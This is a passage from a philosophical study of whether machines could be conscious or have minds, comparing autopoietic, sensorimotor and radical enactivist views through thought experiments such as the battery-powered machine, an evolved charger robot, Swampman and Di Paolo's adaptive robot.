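To separate skill from life, Degenaar and O'Regan imagine two systems. One is a living thing that can do only what a guided missile does. It gets nutrients only when it tracks its target successfully, so its skill is properly integrated with its metabolism. The other is their battery-powered machine, which walks, talks and writes papers about its own consciousness but does not maintain itself. An observer can tell its conscious responses from its unconscious ones by its behaviour, as with a person.

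| | Living tracker | Battery-powered machine |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Only those of a guided missile | An enormous range, shared with people |
| Maintains itself | Yes | No |
| Verdict they attribute to autopoietic enactivists | Conscious | Not conscious |
| Sensorimotor verdict | Not conscious | Conscious |

The living tracker is a weaker counterexample than it looks. The autopoietic verdict on it does not follow from Degenaar and O'Regan's own definition of autopoietic enactivism, which says that self-production is a necessary part of consciousness, not that it is enough. Thompson has since argued that a creature can respond to good and bad conditions without feeling them, so he could say that the tracker makes sense of its target and leave open whether it feels anything.

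The battery-powered machine is a serious problem for autopoietic enactivists, because anyone who holds that consciousness requires self-production has to deny that the machine is conscious. Degenaar and O'Regan argue that this requirement ignores how we learn and apply the word "conscious". A child learns what it is to see by being around people who look at things, reach for them and talk about them. "We do not appear to make use of knowledge of metabolism", they write. If self-production were required, we would have to find out whether the machine has a metabolism before deciding whether it sees, even though it does everything that leads us to say that people see. They quote the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that an "inner process" stands in need of outward criteria.

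Degenaar and O'Regan also put the challenge in terms borrowed from horror films. A "zombie" has all our behaviour and senses but no experience, while the "living dead" have the same behaviour and senses but do not maintain themselves. An autopoietic enactivist who thinks that the living dead could exist must accept that zombies could too, which enactivists usually want to avoid. The enactivist could reply that only a living thing could acquire such a range of skills. Degenaar and O'Regan accept that this may be true, but point out that life would then matter because of the skills it made possible, which is their own view. They say they cannot claim to have proved it.

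### Machines of late 2026

In 2015, Degenaar and O'Regan could explain how robots differ from people by pointing to most robots' severely restricted skills, without mentioning metabolism. That explanation is less secure now. *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness* describes AI systems and robots as increasingly human-like in conversation, problem solving and purposeful action. A language model can now write a paper about the mystery of its own consciousness in minutes, so this is among the easiest of the battery-powered machine's activities to reproduce, though it may once have sounded the most fanciful.

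But, as with softness, a model can write about red without being able to see it. Many models can also describe pictures, but a model that is simply given a picture makes no movement that would change its view. Robots have sensors and limbs, though they still deal with a much narrower range of places, objects and people than an ordinary adult can. The imagined machine has the adult's range in a single system, and its talk expresses what it sees and touches.

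Today's machines also provide less evidence for distinguishing conscious responses from unconscious ones. An attentive driver can report the colour of the car ahead, but a distracted driver may be unable to. A robot that logged every sensor reading could report them all, so it would not show this contrast. An engineer could build the contrast in, but the robot's reports would also have to depend on what it had just sensed.

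### What matters to a perceiver

Netland replies that enactivists require perception to involve adaptive autonomy, not metabolism, so it doesn't matter whether a machine eats. This autonomy can arise in a creature's chemistry, in how it senses and moves, or in its dealings with others. He reports that Di Paolo and Thompson have both left open whether it depends on autopoiesis. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) make the living body part of cognition but add "understood as an autonomous system", which leaves room for Netland's reading. They also mention a proposal that bodily life-regulation is a constitutive part of consciousness, which is much harder to reconcile with a conscious machine that runs on batteries.

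Netland then argues that skill does not account for an essential part of perception, which is that perceived things matter to the perceiver. The same cup can look like a welcome drink or like a nuisance sitting where you want to put your papers. To a footballer, a ball rolling past may look like a chance to score. On his view, what stands out in a scene and what recedes already depends on what perceivers care about, so they do not first register a neutral scene and then add an attitude.

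Degenaar and O'Regan suggested that seeing a friend's sadness may include a tendency to comfort her. Netland answers that this tendency needs explaining too. You want to comfort her because her sadness moves you, so the tendency cannot be what makes it move you. This is a good reply to the suggestion as they stated it. But a sensorimotor theorist could try to explain the tendency by your history with her, and Netland still has to show that being moved requires autonomy. He argues that things matter to perceivers because their own future is at stake. What happens to the cup or the friend is part of what will happen to the perceivers, who have to maintain themselves through it.

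As evidence that perception and emotion are not separate, he cites Riener and colleagues, who found that mood affects how steep a slope looks, and Salmela and colleagues, who linked depression to differences in how people see contrast. These findings make it harder to treat perception as a neutral process that emotion merely follows. But they do not show that emotion is part of perceiving, since something can influence perception without being part of it, just as temperature can change a camera's readings.

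Netland agrees with Degenaar and O'Regan that a theory of perception should start from behaviour. He considers the objection that perception might have a hidden nature, as Venus does. People learned the name "Venus" by seeing a bright point in the sky, which told them very little about what Venus is. He rejects the comparison because if perception were entirely hidden in the brain or in private experience, we would no longer know what the word was for. But he says that when we watch other people perceive, we see them respond to things that matter to them as well as exercise skill. He concludes that living behaviour is itself an outward criterion of perception, and that Degenaar and O'Regan have mistaken one part of it, skill, for the whole.

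He adds that every perceiver so far has been alive, so anyone who says that perception does not need autonomy has moved away from the cases that gave the word "perception" its meaning. This argument is less convincing, because everything that flew under its own power was also alive until people built aircraft, and flying turned out not to require life.

The battery-powered machine would also seem to meet his criterion, since it behaves as though things mattered to it. Netland answers that imitating a perceiver is not enough. He quotes Di Paolo, who wrote that an artificial system might convincingly emulate meaningful action, but "this is not the same as the system acting meaningfully". Yet Netland concedes that if a machine behaved like a perceiver for long enough, we would need very good reasons to deny that it perceived. He does not count this as a victory for the sensorimotor theory, because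 he thinks such a machine would also meet the behavioural criteria for adaptive autonomy.

Enactivists define autonomy by how a system's processes depend on one another, which behaviour alone may not reveal. If the machine's behaviour is enough to establish its autonomy, his verdict on it will be hard to distinguish from the sensorimotor one. If it is not enough, we have to examine the processes that produce the behaviour, and the complaint about outward criteria applies again.

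Looking behind the behaviour may be less objectionable than Degenaar and O'Regan suggest. If we learned that a person in another room had been controlling the machine all along, we would stop saying that the machine saw anything, even though nobody learns the word "see" by checking for hidden operators. A sensorimotor theorist can explain this by saying that the skills belonged to the operator. But then it matters whose skills they are, which is what Thompson was asking.

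His second premise, that knowledge needs a knower, therefore still stands, as does the claim that a missile is not autonomous. The premise that only autonomous systems can be knowers remains unproved. Netland makes a plausible case that things matter to perceivers, but inferring from this that perceivers must be self-maintaining still depends on autopoietic theory. A stronger version of the premise, which requires metabolism, has even less support, and Netland does not defend it.

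### Noë between unity and skill

Noë has given two different reasons for doubting that robots are conscious. In *Action in Perception* (2004), which Degenaar and O'Regan quote, he writes that living beings are "by dint of being alive, potentially conscious". Their unity makes it plausible that they could keep track of how their sensations vary with their movements, and a robot seems to lack this unity. But on the previous page, he says that primitive awareness becomes more plausible as a creature's sensorimotor repertoire grows more complex. He also declines to rule out from the start that nonliving things could be conscious.

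These reasons give opposite results for the imagined systems. The living tracker has the unity of a living thing but hardly any repertoire, while the battery-powered machine has a vast repertoire but is not alive. Degenaar and O'Regan suggest that Noë could find the unity in the skills themselves and in how they come together in speech, thought and deliberate action. The battery-powered machine could then have that unity too. But according to Netland, Noë's later books give biology a role in perception and consciousness that conflicts with Degenaar and O'Regan's view.

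Keeping track of a pattern requires some unity. If one device recorded a robot's movements and another recorded its sensations, and nothing connected the two records, the robot could not learn how movement changes sensation. But a shared memory would solve that problem. If Noë thinks a perceiver needs the unity of a living thing, he has to give a reason other than the need to keep track of patterns.

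### A web of habits

In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran find the unity in how a perceiver's skills sustain one another. Netland explains the proposal with the book's example of someone lighting a cigarette. The smoker has to put the cigarette between their lips, find the lighter and strike it, in the right order and in the right way. These actions help maintain a stable and coherent repertoire of actions, and with it the person's identity as a smoker, even though they don't help the body survive. On this view, called sensorimotor autonomy, things can be good or bad for a perceiver because of how they affect that repertoire. The subject that Thompson found missing would be the self-sustaining web of habits.

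An example shows how habits could have the closure and precariousness that enactivists require. Suppose a writer makes coffee every morning, takes it to her desk, and writes until late, which makes her want coffee the next morning. Each of the three habits starts with a strength of 100, loses a fifth of its strength each day, and gains 20 points if she performs it that day. Because each habit sets up the next, she performs all three or none, and she can perform them only while each has a strength of at least 50.

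While the routine continues, each habit loses 20 points a day and gains 20, so it stays at 100. When the coffee machine breaks, the strengths fall to 80, 64 and 51 over three days, and to 41 on the fourth. If she repairs the machine after three days, the routine recovers, and the strengths rise to 61 and then 69 over the next two days. If she waits until the fourth day, the habits are too weak to restart, although her body is healthy. She could prevent this by noticing that the routine was slipping and switching to tea. This would be a form of adaptivity, with the end of the routine as the boundary to avoid.

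An engineer could build a robot that was not alive but whose skills weakened without use, and in which using one skill created occasions to use others. Degenaar and O'Regan report that Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that we might give robots "the mechanisms for acquiring a way of life, that is, with habits" instead of life itself. He thought this might be enough for a robot to be directed at things in its own right, because it would be preserving one way of life rather than another.

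One objection is that the engineer chose how fast the robot's skills fade, but people do not choose how fast their habits fade either. Another is that the robot could survive for a month with its power off, since its skills would fade only while it was running. Frozen embryos can survive for years with their metabolism stopped, which weakens this objection. Still, an embryo needs special treatment to survive the pause, whereas stored skills last unless something damages them.

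A more serious problem is that the requirement seems too easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner with three fading routines could have a small web of habits, yet few people would believe that the carpet appears to it. Defenders of sensorimotor autonomy could say that the web is too small, but they would then have to require the breadth of skill that Degenaar and O'Regan emphasise. Or they could say that the vacuum cleaner makes sense of the carpet without feeling anything, but then the web would explain how there can be an agent without explaining experience. Kiverstein's suggestion goes beyond agency by making know-how the basis of a first-person point of view, but it raises the same question of how much know-how is enough.

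Sensorimotor autonomy also changes the question about the battery-powered machine. Suppose one version stores its skills permanently, so that they work equally well whether or not it uses them, while in a second version the skills support one another and fade if neglected. The two might behave identically for an afternoon, and Degenaar and O'Regan would call both conscious. Netland would have a reason to accept only the second. Over several years, the second machine would lose the skills it neglected, and if it was adaptive it would seek out chances to practise those it was about to lose. An observer could then find evidence of autonomy in its behaviour, whether or not it ate.

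## Whether training could give a machine a basic mind

The radical enactivists Hutto and Myin hold that a creature with a basic mind is directed at things because selection and learning shaped its responses to them. They can therefore judge a machine by how its responses were shaped, without asking whether its habits sustain one another. Engineers also shape machines by keeping what works. If their methods count as the right kind of selection, a trained robot could be directed at things much as a frog is, without being alive.

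### How a trait gets a function

A trait's selected-effect function is the past effect that explains why selection retained the trait. The philosopher Justin Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, gives the example of zebra stripes. Biting flies tend not to land on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more descendants than plain ones. The function of the stripes is therefore to deter flies. The stripes also entertain people on safari, but that isn't their function, because it played no part in their spread.

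On this theory, a thing's function depends on its history. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping it. Its present condition determines only whether it can perform that function.

The traditional version of the theory covers only things that reproduce or are copied. That excludes brain cells and the connections between them, although some connections outlast others because of what they do. In an earlier paper, *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), Garson argued that outlasting a rival can confer a function, just as out-reproducing one can. Learning by trial and error can confer functions too. An infant might find that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than other cries, and come to use it more. Bringing the father is then a function of that cry, even if evolution never favoured it.

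This extension risks assigning functions to things that have none. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks the function of hardness is to resist the waves. Garson first answered that rocks on a beach do not affect one another's survival. Critics then pointed to rocks in a tumbler, which grind each other down. In 2024 Garson therefore tightened the definition. A function is an activity that caused a trait to reproduce or persist better than others in a population, and a population consists of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects by drawing on common resources. Two mice racing for one food pellet meet this condition, but rocks do not because they use nothing up.

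### A thousand controllers and one charger

Suppose engineers want a small wheeled robot to find its charger, which has a lamp on top. They generate 1,000 controllers at random, try each one in the robot, and keep those that reach the charger within ten minutes. They then make 1,000 slightly varied copies of the controllers they kept and use these in the next round. In 100 of the original controllers, a connection from the light sensor to the wheels happens to steer the robot towards the lamp. Controllers with this connection reach the charger 60% of the time, and the rest reach it by chance 5% of the time. For simplicity, the table leaves out variations that create or destroy the connection.

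| Round | Controllers with the connection | Of these, reach the charger | Controllers without it | Of these, reach the charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 900 | 45 |
| 2 | 571 | 343 | 429 | 21 |
| 3 | 941 | 565 | 59 | 3 |

By the fourth round, 995 of the 1,000 controllers have the connection. In Garson's terms, the connection is the trait and bringing the robot to the charger is its effect. The connection spread because of this effect, since the engineers copied the controllers that reached the charger. The controllers are of the same type and compete for a limited number of places, so each one that succeeds leaves less room for copies of the others. The connection therefore has the function of bringing the robot to the charger. If it also makes the robot wobble, the wobble is a side effect. If dust covers the light sensor, the connection keeps its function but can't perform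 it.

The robot now has a target in roughly the sense that the frog does, and that target is ambiguous in the same way. The lamp and the charger were always in the same place. If someone moves the lamp to a windowsill and the robot drives to the window, its past successes alone do not determine whether it has missed the charger or found the lamp.

Garson intends the theory for biological functions, so applying it to controllers is an extension. An example Garson takes from the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner suggests some caution. A machine copies ball bearings, and by an accident of its design, smoother bearings are more likely to fall into the gaps where it copies them. Eventually most bearings are smooth, yet Schaffner thinks we would not want to say their smoothness has a function. If the bearings compete for a limited number of gaps, they seem to meet Garson's revised definition as well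 as the controllers do. The engineers wanted the robot to reach the charger, whereas nobody wanted smooth bearings, but relying on that difference would make functions depend on people's goals, which Garson's theory is meant to avoid.

### Adjusting a single network

Engineers train most neural networks differently, with a method called gradient training. They start with one network and a measure of its error. For each weight, an algorithm calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

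A controller with a single weight, w, might turn the robot by w times the angle to the lamp. If the lamp is 10 degrees to the left and w is 0.2, the robot turns 2 degrees and stops 8 degrees short. The squared error is (10w − 10)², or 64, and its slope is 20 × (10w − 10) = −160. The slope is negative, so increasing w will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.001, w rises by 0.16 to 0.36, and the next turn is only 6.4 degrees short. One more step takes w to 0.488.

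The algorithm calculated how to change the weight without trying the alternatives. The network had no rival controller to outlast, and nothing reproduced, so the network as a whole does not meet Garson's definition.

One could instead look for a population inside the network, as Garson does in the brain. Suppose two connections both carry the lamp's direction to the wheels, and the robot turns by the sum of their contributions. Each connection grows in proportion to the remaining error, so if one already produces most of the turn, the other grows little. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so connections fade unless they help reduce the error. This is somewhat like synapses competing to survive. But it is a stretch to call the remaining error a shared resource, since it only measures how far the whole network's output is from the right answer.

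Reinforcement learning fits the definition better. The robot tries various actions, and the algorithm makes the ones that led to a reward more likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, raising the chance of a left turn from 33% to 60% leaves 40% for all other actions. The infant's cries compete in much the same way. The test for selection is whether the machine tried something and the result changed how likely it was to do it again, so an algorithm can meet it even if it uses gradients to make the adjustment.

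Another way to acquire functions does not require a population. The philosopher Brandon Conley, drawing on Ruth Millikan, argues that a synapse can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it, if the mechanism's own function is to produce such things. By the same reasoning, trained weights could derive functions from the training algorithm, which people keep using because it produces useful networks. The weights' functions would then come from what people use the algorithm for.

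### Which kinds of selection count

A radical enactivist could hold that any process of selection can direct a system at things. Several points in Hutto and Myin's work support this view. They count individual learning, as well as inheritance, as a source of such directedness. Froese observes that in 2013 they discussed the movements of behaviour-based robots and what insects do almost interchangeably. He also remarks that selection by artificial evolution, as in the charger example, would matter on a theory of intentionality like Millikan's, which Hutto and Myin adapt. Such selection makes no difference for an autopoietic enactivist.

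Other wording favours restricting selection to living lineages. Thompson, reviewing Hutto and Myin's 2017 book, quotes their claim that covariance and "the norms of biological functionality" are all we need to understand basic minds. But the theory of selected effects seems to offer no reason for the restriction. Shepherds influenced which dogs had puppies because they wanted dogs that could herd, yet a sheepdog is still directed at the sheep. If human choice doesn't prevent selection from giving dogs this directedness, a radical enactivist has to explain why it would prevent selection from giving it to a controller.

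One answer is that selection must serve the system's own interests. The engineers could have kept the controllers that drove the robot off a table, and the same procedure would have given those controllers' connections the function of driving it off. We can remove the engineers by imagining a warehouse where robots that have charged themselves copy their controllers onto robots that have run flat. Charging then causes the copying directly, without anyone scoring the results. Still, this would not show that the robots have interests, any more than the salmon's evolved journey shows that dying upriver is in its interest. If Hutto and Myin borrowed an account of interests from autopoietic enactivists, they would also take on the requirement of self-maintenance.

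These passages don't cover whether selection by an engineer counts, so any answer drawn from them is an inference. They fit the broad view best, with the qualification that a basic mind is an active, adaptive agent and not just a part with a function. On that reading, the evolved charger robot meets the historical requirement, and a robot trained by reinforcement learning probably does too. A network trained only by correcting its errors is a more doubtful case. It would still be unclear whether the charger robot is enough of an agent to have a basic mind.

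### Whether training makes words refer

A parallel debate concerns language models. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every unknown word leads only to more unknown words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same question about models that process words as vectors, or lists of numbers. They argue that a model's internal states can be about things in the world, regardless of how people interpret its output, if the states carry information about those things and have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying it. They conclude that models trained only on text can meet both conditions. The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps the conditions and the conclusion.

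Most people have no direct contact with uranium, but they learn about it from others and can still refer to it. A language model has no direct contact with it either, but it learned from text by people whose words ultimately depend on such contact. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore treat the model as one more link in the chain connecting the word to uranium.

For the history of selection, they rely mainly on preference tuning, in which human judges compare a model's answers and an algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. If the judges prefer accurate answers, training strengthens internal states that help the model get things right. More tentatively, they argue that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough. Their evidence is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that match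 the board position. When researchers altered those states so that one of the opponent's pieces counted as the player's own, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and isn't what makes language models so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they had meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since quite simple animals have meaningful internal states. This is a fair reply, but it implies that two models could give nearly identical answers even if only one of them had meaningful internal states.

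*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu 2023) draws on Hutto and Myin to make a deeper objection. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so flies helped determine which frogs survived. A language model's connection to the world comes through its human raters. Suppose the raters approve 980 answers, of which 950 are true and 30 are popular misconceptions. Training strengthens whatever produced all 980. Approval therefore explains the model's history better than truth does, and the model's states may have the function of tracking what raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that occasional errors do not prevent selection for accuracy, and they think philosophers worry too much about making content fully determinate. But training rewards the raters' mistakes as reliably as their knowledge, so the problem is more than occasional error. The objection is weaker where training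 includes a test that doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether a program runs.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the authors' 2026 blog post, asks how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose settings engineers also tune until it works. If tuning counts as selection, the controller in an oven might have states that are about heat. This is awkward for radical enactivists too, because on the broadest view of selection the oven would be directed at its target temperature. They can reply that the oven is not an adaptive agent, but directedness would then depend less on the history of selection.

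### From function to content

Hutto and Myin could grant both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions and still reject the conclusion. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state misrepresents the world when it fails in its function of carrying information. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, for example, cells in the visual cortex respond to edges that aren't there. Radical enactivists would agree that the cells have failed to do what selection retained them for, but they deny that a cell misrepresents the world when it fails in this way.

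Radical enactivists can explain a preference-tuned model's answers without supposing that the model is making claims, even though engineers select for true answers. The answers can be true or false because people already use those sentences to make claims. Suppose a trainer rewards a pigeon for pecking a card marked "red" whenever a red lamp is on. Anyone who reads English can treat the pigeon's choice of card as a true statement about the lamp. But the pigeon's training and its sensitivity to the lamp are enough to explain the pecking, and a radical enactivist can explain the model's answers in the same way.

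The comparison is less convincing when a model defends an answer, accepts a correction and applies it later, because Hutto and Myin trace content to practices in which people do these things. They would have to say whether a machine could take part in those practices without the basic mind that people bring to them.

Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about content, they have not shown that a language model has a mind of any kind, as they explicitly say. They think states can have content in a system that understands nothing, while Hutto and Myin think an animal can have a mind without any content. A radical enactivist looking for a basic mind would therefore ask what the model's training directed it at. For a model trained only to predict text, the most obvious candidates are words.

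Both pairs would agree that adding a robot body is not enough. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot, but the designers did not train the model further on whether the robot succeeded. In a 2026 blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast such systems with newer models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines perception and action. Some of the newer models' internal states persist because they help the robot bring about particular results. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this history can give the states content, whereas a radical enactivist could accept that it gives them targets but not content.

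### Swampman and copied weights

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. But he has no past, so on the selected-effect theory his heart does not have the function of pumping blood. If directedness also depends on history, Swampman is not directed at anything when he reaches for a glass of water.

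Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the equivalent result for machines. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. It would give the same answers, but its states would not be about anything, because no history determines which answers count as successes. They add that even brief further training would start to supply such a history. Swampman might similarly acquire his first targets by trial and error within hours of leaving the swamp.

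If an engineer copies the evolved controller into a second robot, the copy has those weights because the original reached the charger, so it inherits the function much as a zebra inherits its stripes. If a third robot's controller were identical by coincidence, all three robots would drive to the charger, and no examination of them would reveal which one lacks a target. Garson's theory implies this because it makes functions depend on history, just as two people can be exactly alike although only one is your sister. This is easier to accept about functions than about minds. If the third robot is directed at nothing, then being directed at the charger makes no difference to how the other two find it.

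Swampman is also a problem for Hutto and Myin's division between why a creature behaves as it does and how, because he has the present processes without the history. Myin and Jan Degenaar's account of dreaming raises the same difficulty. In a passage that Froese quotes, they write that what a dreamer experiences depends almost entirely on "one's attunement to previous interactive regularities". Swampman can dream on his first night if attunement is a present condition of the body, but not if it includes the past dealings that produced it, even though his brain is exactly like Davidson's. A radical enactivist could choose the first reading for experience and still require history for directedness, but then swampman might dream vividly of a glass of water without being directed at anything.

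### Self-maintenance, selection and skill as sources of norms

Autopoietic enactivists would accept that swampman has a mind as soon as he exists, because he breathes and repairs himself, and so things can go well or badly for him. Sensorimotor enactivists such as Degenaar and O'Regan would also accept this, because he has all of Davidson's skills. The table shows what each approach would count as success in four cases.

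| Case | Present self-maintenance | Past selection | Current skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved charger robot | Nothing, since it does not maintain itself | Reaching the charger | Steering well by the lamp |
| Robot with a copied controller | Nothing | Reaching the charger | Steering well by the lamp |
| Robot with a coincidental duplicate | Nothing | Nothing until it has a history | Steering well by the lamp |
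| Swampman | Staying alive | Nothing at first | Doing well whatever Davidson could do |

The entries for skill depend on knowing what the skill is for. If dust covers the robot's light sensor, its ability to steer by the lamp is replaced by an ability to wander, and its present abilities alone do not show that this is a failure. Buhrmann and colleagues left open where the standard for a sensorimotor strategy comes from. Past selection could supply it, because the robot's history gives us a reason to say that it is doing something wrong when it wanders.

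Selection can also supply more specific standards than self-maintenance. A bird's song may have the function of attracting a mate, though the bird would survive without singing. But selection can set standards that conflict. Garson accepts that evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, while learning gives it the function of pursuing cocaine. Both histories are real, and we can't determine from either one which pursuit is good for the person. An autopoietic enactivist can at least say that cocaine is bad for someone it is killing.

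Thompson, in his review of Hutto and Myin, writes that enactivists have long argued that selected functions are not enough to explain the autonomy of living beings or their biological norms. He adds that "maybe someday" an artificial agent or robot will be autonomous and adaptive too. Training might help engineers build one, but on the autopoietic view its norms would come from how it maintained itself once built. The charger robot's history gives it something to aim at, but it lacks norms of this kind because a flat battery does it no harm.

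## Robots built on enactive principles and grades of embodiment

A flat battery does not harm a robot that recharges itself, because the robot is the same machine whether or not it is running. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argue that for things to go well or badly for a robot itself, engineers would have to build a machine that produces its own identity and regulates its interactions with the world to maintain that identity. Engineers have made much more progress on this regulation than on self-production.

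### What embodied AI left out

Froese and Ziemke criticised embodied AI, the field that grew out of Brooks's robots. Its researchers put machines with sensors and motors into real or simulated surroundings and let the body handle part of the task. Froese and Ziemke thought this was real progress, because a robot that keeps checking the world avoids much of the difficulty of deciding which stored facts matter now. But Brooks himself had remarked that robots were still far less robust and flexible than living things, and had wondered whether everyone had missed some general truth about life.

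Dreyfus went further and called the field a failure. He argued that things could matter to a robot as they do to us only if it had a detailed model of a body and motivations like ours, and he saw no chance of anyone building such a model. Froese and Ziemke replied that copying a body in ever finer detail would not explain why having a body makes anything matter. They wanted to find the minimum conditions for things to matter, which they thought even simple organisms meet, and then build something simple that meets them.

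Other roboticists had tried to supply motivation directly. Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. Suppose the "hunger" input rises from 0 to 1 over time, and the robot heads for food once it exceeds 0.7. If we renamed the input "boredom" and the food "toys", the robot would behave exactly as before. For Froese and Ziemke, such an input only complicates the route from sensors to motors, and any talk of the robot's desires is a metaphor. Renaming alone can't show that the robot lacks desires, since the nerve signals that make an animal look for food have no labels either. But an animal starves if it ignores those signals, while Parisi's robot would be unharmed if its hunger input stayed at 1 indefinitely.

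Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that satisfy a "viability constraint". They imagined a robot that roams a tabletop without stopping or falling off. Froese and Ziemke asked what would happen if someone also required the robot to stay on one side of the table. It would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although the crossing made no difference to the robot. This is a good objection to arbitrary constraints, but it is weaker against the table's edge, because a fall might smash the robot whatever anyone had stipulated.

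### Two design principles

The principle of constitutive autonomy requires a system to be capable of "generating its own systemic identity". Engineers would therefore have to design an environment in which an agent forms and then behaves as they hoped. Froese and Ziemke call this the problem of engineering second-order emergence. It seems to rule out artificial evolution as well as ordinary design, because evolution selects among individuals that someone must roughly specify in advance.

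Success would have a practical benefit, since a system that regulated its own organisation would, unlike a thermostat, also protect whatever did the regulating.

Froese and Ziemke call constitutive autonomy the "hard problem" of enactive AI and doubt that anyone yet has the tools to solve it. Researchers would not know how to recognise a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour, because it has no visible edge like the membrane biologists can look for in a self-producing cell. The principle of constitutive autonomy also applies only "at some level of description", so a system might be autonomous on one description and not on another. Froese and Ziemke add that natural agents may depend on particular materials and flows of energy as well as on the right organisation.

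The principle of adaptivity requires a system to actively regulate its sensing and moving in relation to a limit on its viability. In practice, events must be able to reorganise the robot internally, whereas roboticists had mostly studied how a robot's internal organisation produces its behaviour. Froese and Ziemke deliberately left open where the limit comes from, so engineers can study adaptivity using limits they choose themselves. A robot built that way would still not make sense of anything, because they hold that sense-making also requires constitutive autonomy.

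### Attempts at self-production

EcoBot-II, a robot by Chris Melhuish and colleagues, carries microbes that turn unrefined biomass into electricity to power it. This resembles a metabolism, but the robot does not build itself, and it merely stops when the power runs out. Melhuish and colleagues describe EcoBot-II as a symbiosis between a robot and microbes.

Froese and Ziemke then suggest that if a future version gathered all its own food, the autonomous system might be the loop between foraging and microbes rather than the robot. Foraging would keep the microbes alive, the microbes would power the foraging, and each process would stop without the other. The loop resembles the software agent that pays for its own servers, except that the microbes' need for food doesn't depend on a rule someone made. If such loops count, constitutive autonomy may be easier to achieve than the "hard problem"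 suggests, but the loop's interest in continuing would not obviously be an interest of the robot.

Artificial-life researchers Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki came closer by simulating a cell on a grid whose membrane keeps breaking and repairing itself. When repair material is more plentiful on one side, the cell drifts that way because its membrane breaks and mends more often on the other side. Round cells drift faster than spiky ones. The cell was not programmed with a rule for finding material, so Froese and Ziemke treat it as a minimal model of a system whose goals are its own.

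However, the simulated cell does not adjust its drifting to how well it is doing. Froese and Ziemke suggested letting the cell's activity control how readily pieces of membrane come loose, which would change its shape and therefore its speed. At the time, nobody had made an artificial system with both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. Froese and Ziemke concluded that Brooks had been too ambitious in starting with insects, and that researchers should first try to understand the intelligence of bacteria.

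Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, report that machines that physically produce themselves have proved hard to design, and that some researchers have turned to robots with self-sustaining habits instead. They propose to model such robots with the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms keep themselves in the states expected of them. Because the same mathematics describes two pendulums that fall into step, they restrict their proposal to systems that choose actions by the results they expect, such as a simulated bacterium that learned to follow a chemical gradient. Critics object that the mathematics treats agent and environment symmetrically, although the agent is supposed to do the regulating. Kiverstein and colleagues think the approach can survive such objections, but they know of nobody who has yet built the models it would need.

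### A robot that adapts to inverted vision

Adaptivity has been easier to study, and Di Paolo's simulated robot of 2000 is the classic experiment. People who wear distorting goggles, as Kohler's subjects did, eventually adapt to them, even though evolution probably did not prepare them for such a disturbance. Di Paolo wanted a robot that could adapt in a similar way.

The robot has a light sensor on each side and must approach a series of lamps, which appear one at a time in random places. A small neural network controls it. Each neuron has a target range of firing rates. If a neuron leaves its range, a rule changes the strengths of its incoming connections until it returns. Artificial evolution set these rules, favouring robots that reached the lamps and kept their neurons in range.

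Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. At first the robots avoided the lamps. This pushed their neurons out of range, the connections began to change, and some of the robots eventually approached lamps again. The robots recovered in the same way from other disruptions that had never occurred during their evolution.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron should fire between 30 and 70 times a second, and it fires 50 times a second as the robot approaches a lamp. After the swap, the robot turns away, less light reaches it, and the rate drops to 20. The rule keeps altering the neuron's connections until the rate returns to at least 30. If that happens only when the robot is facing the lamp, the robot will have recovered its skill, although the rule does not refer to lamps.

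The neuron might also get back to 30 by strengthening its connection to another busy neuron. Its rate would then be fine in the dark, and the robot would settle down while still avoiding lamps. Froese and Ziemke recognise this problem and say the link between internal stability and successful behaviour is largely arbitrary. The link is tighter in an animal, because an animal that never finds food can't keep its chemistry stable for long.

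The experiment is good evidence that a machine can recover from a new disturbance without a model of what has gone wrong. It compares well with an agent by Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey, which learned whether food lay up or down a temperature gradient and relearned when this changed. Evolution had selected their agent for that ability, whereas none of Di Paolo's robots had been exposed to swapped sensors before. But Di Paolo chose the firing ranges, and a robot whose neurons stayed outside them would suffer no damage. The experiment therefore captures adaptivity without the self-maintenance that is supposed to give it a purpose.

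### Machines with something to lose

One way to make damage matter to a machine is to build it so that it is easily damaged. In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed robots made of soft materials with many sensors. The robots' overriding goal would be to keep their internal states within safe limits. Man and Damasio suggested that such robots might develop an equivalent of feelings, since feelings in animals reflect the state of the body.

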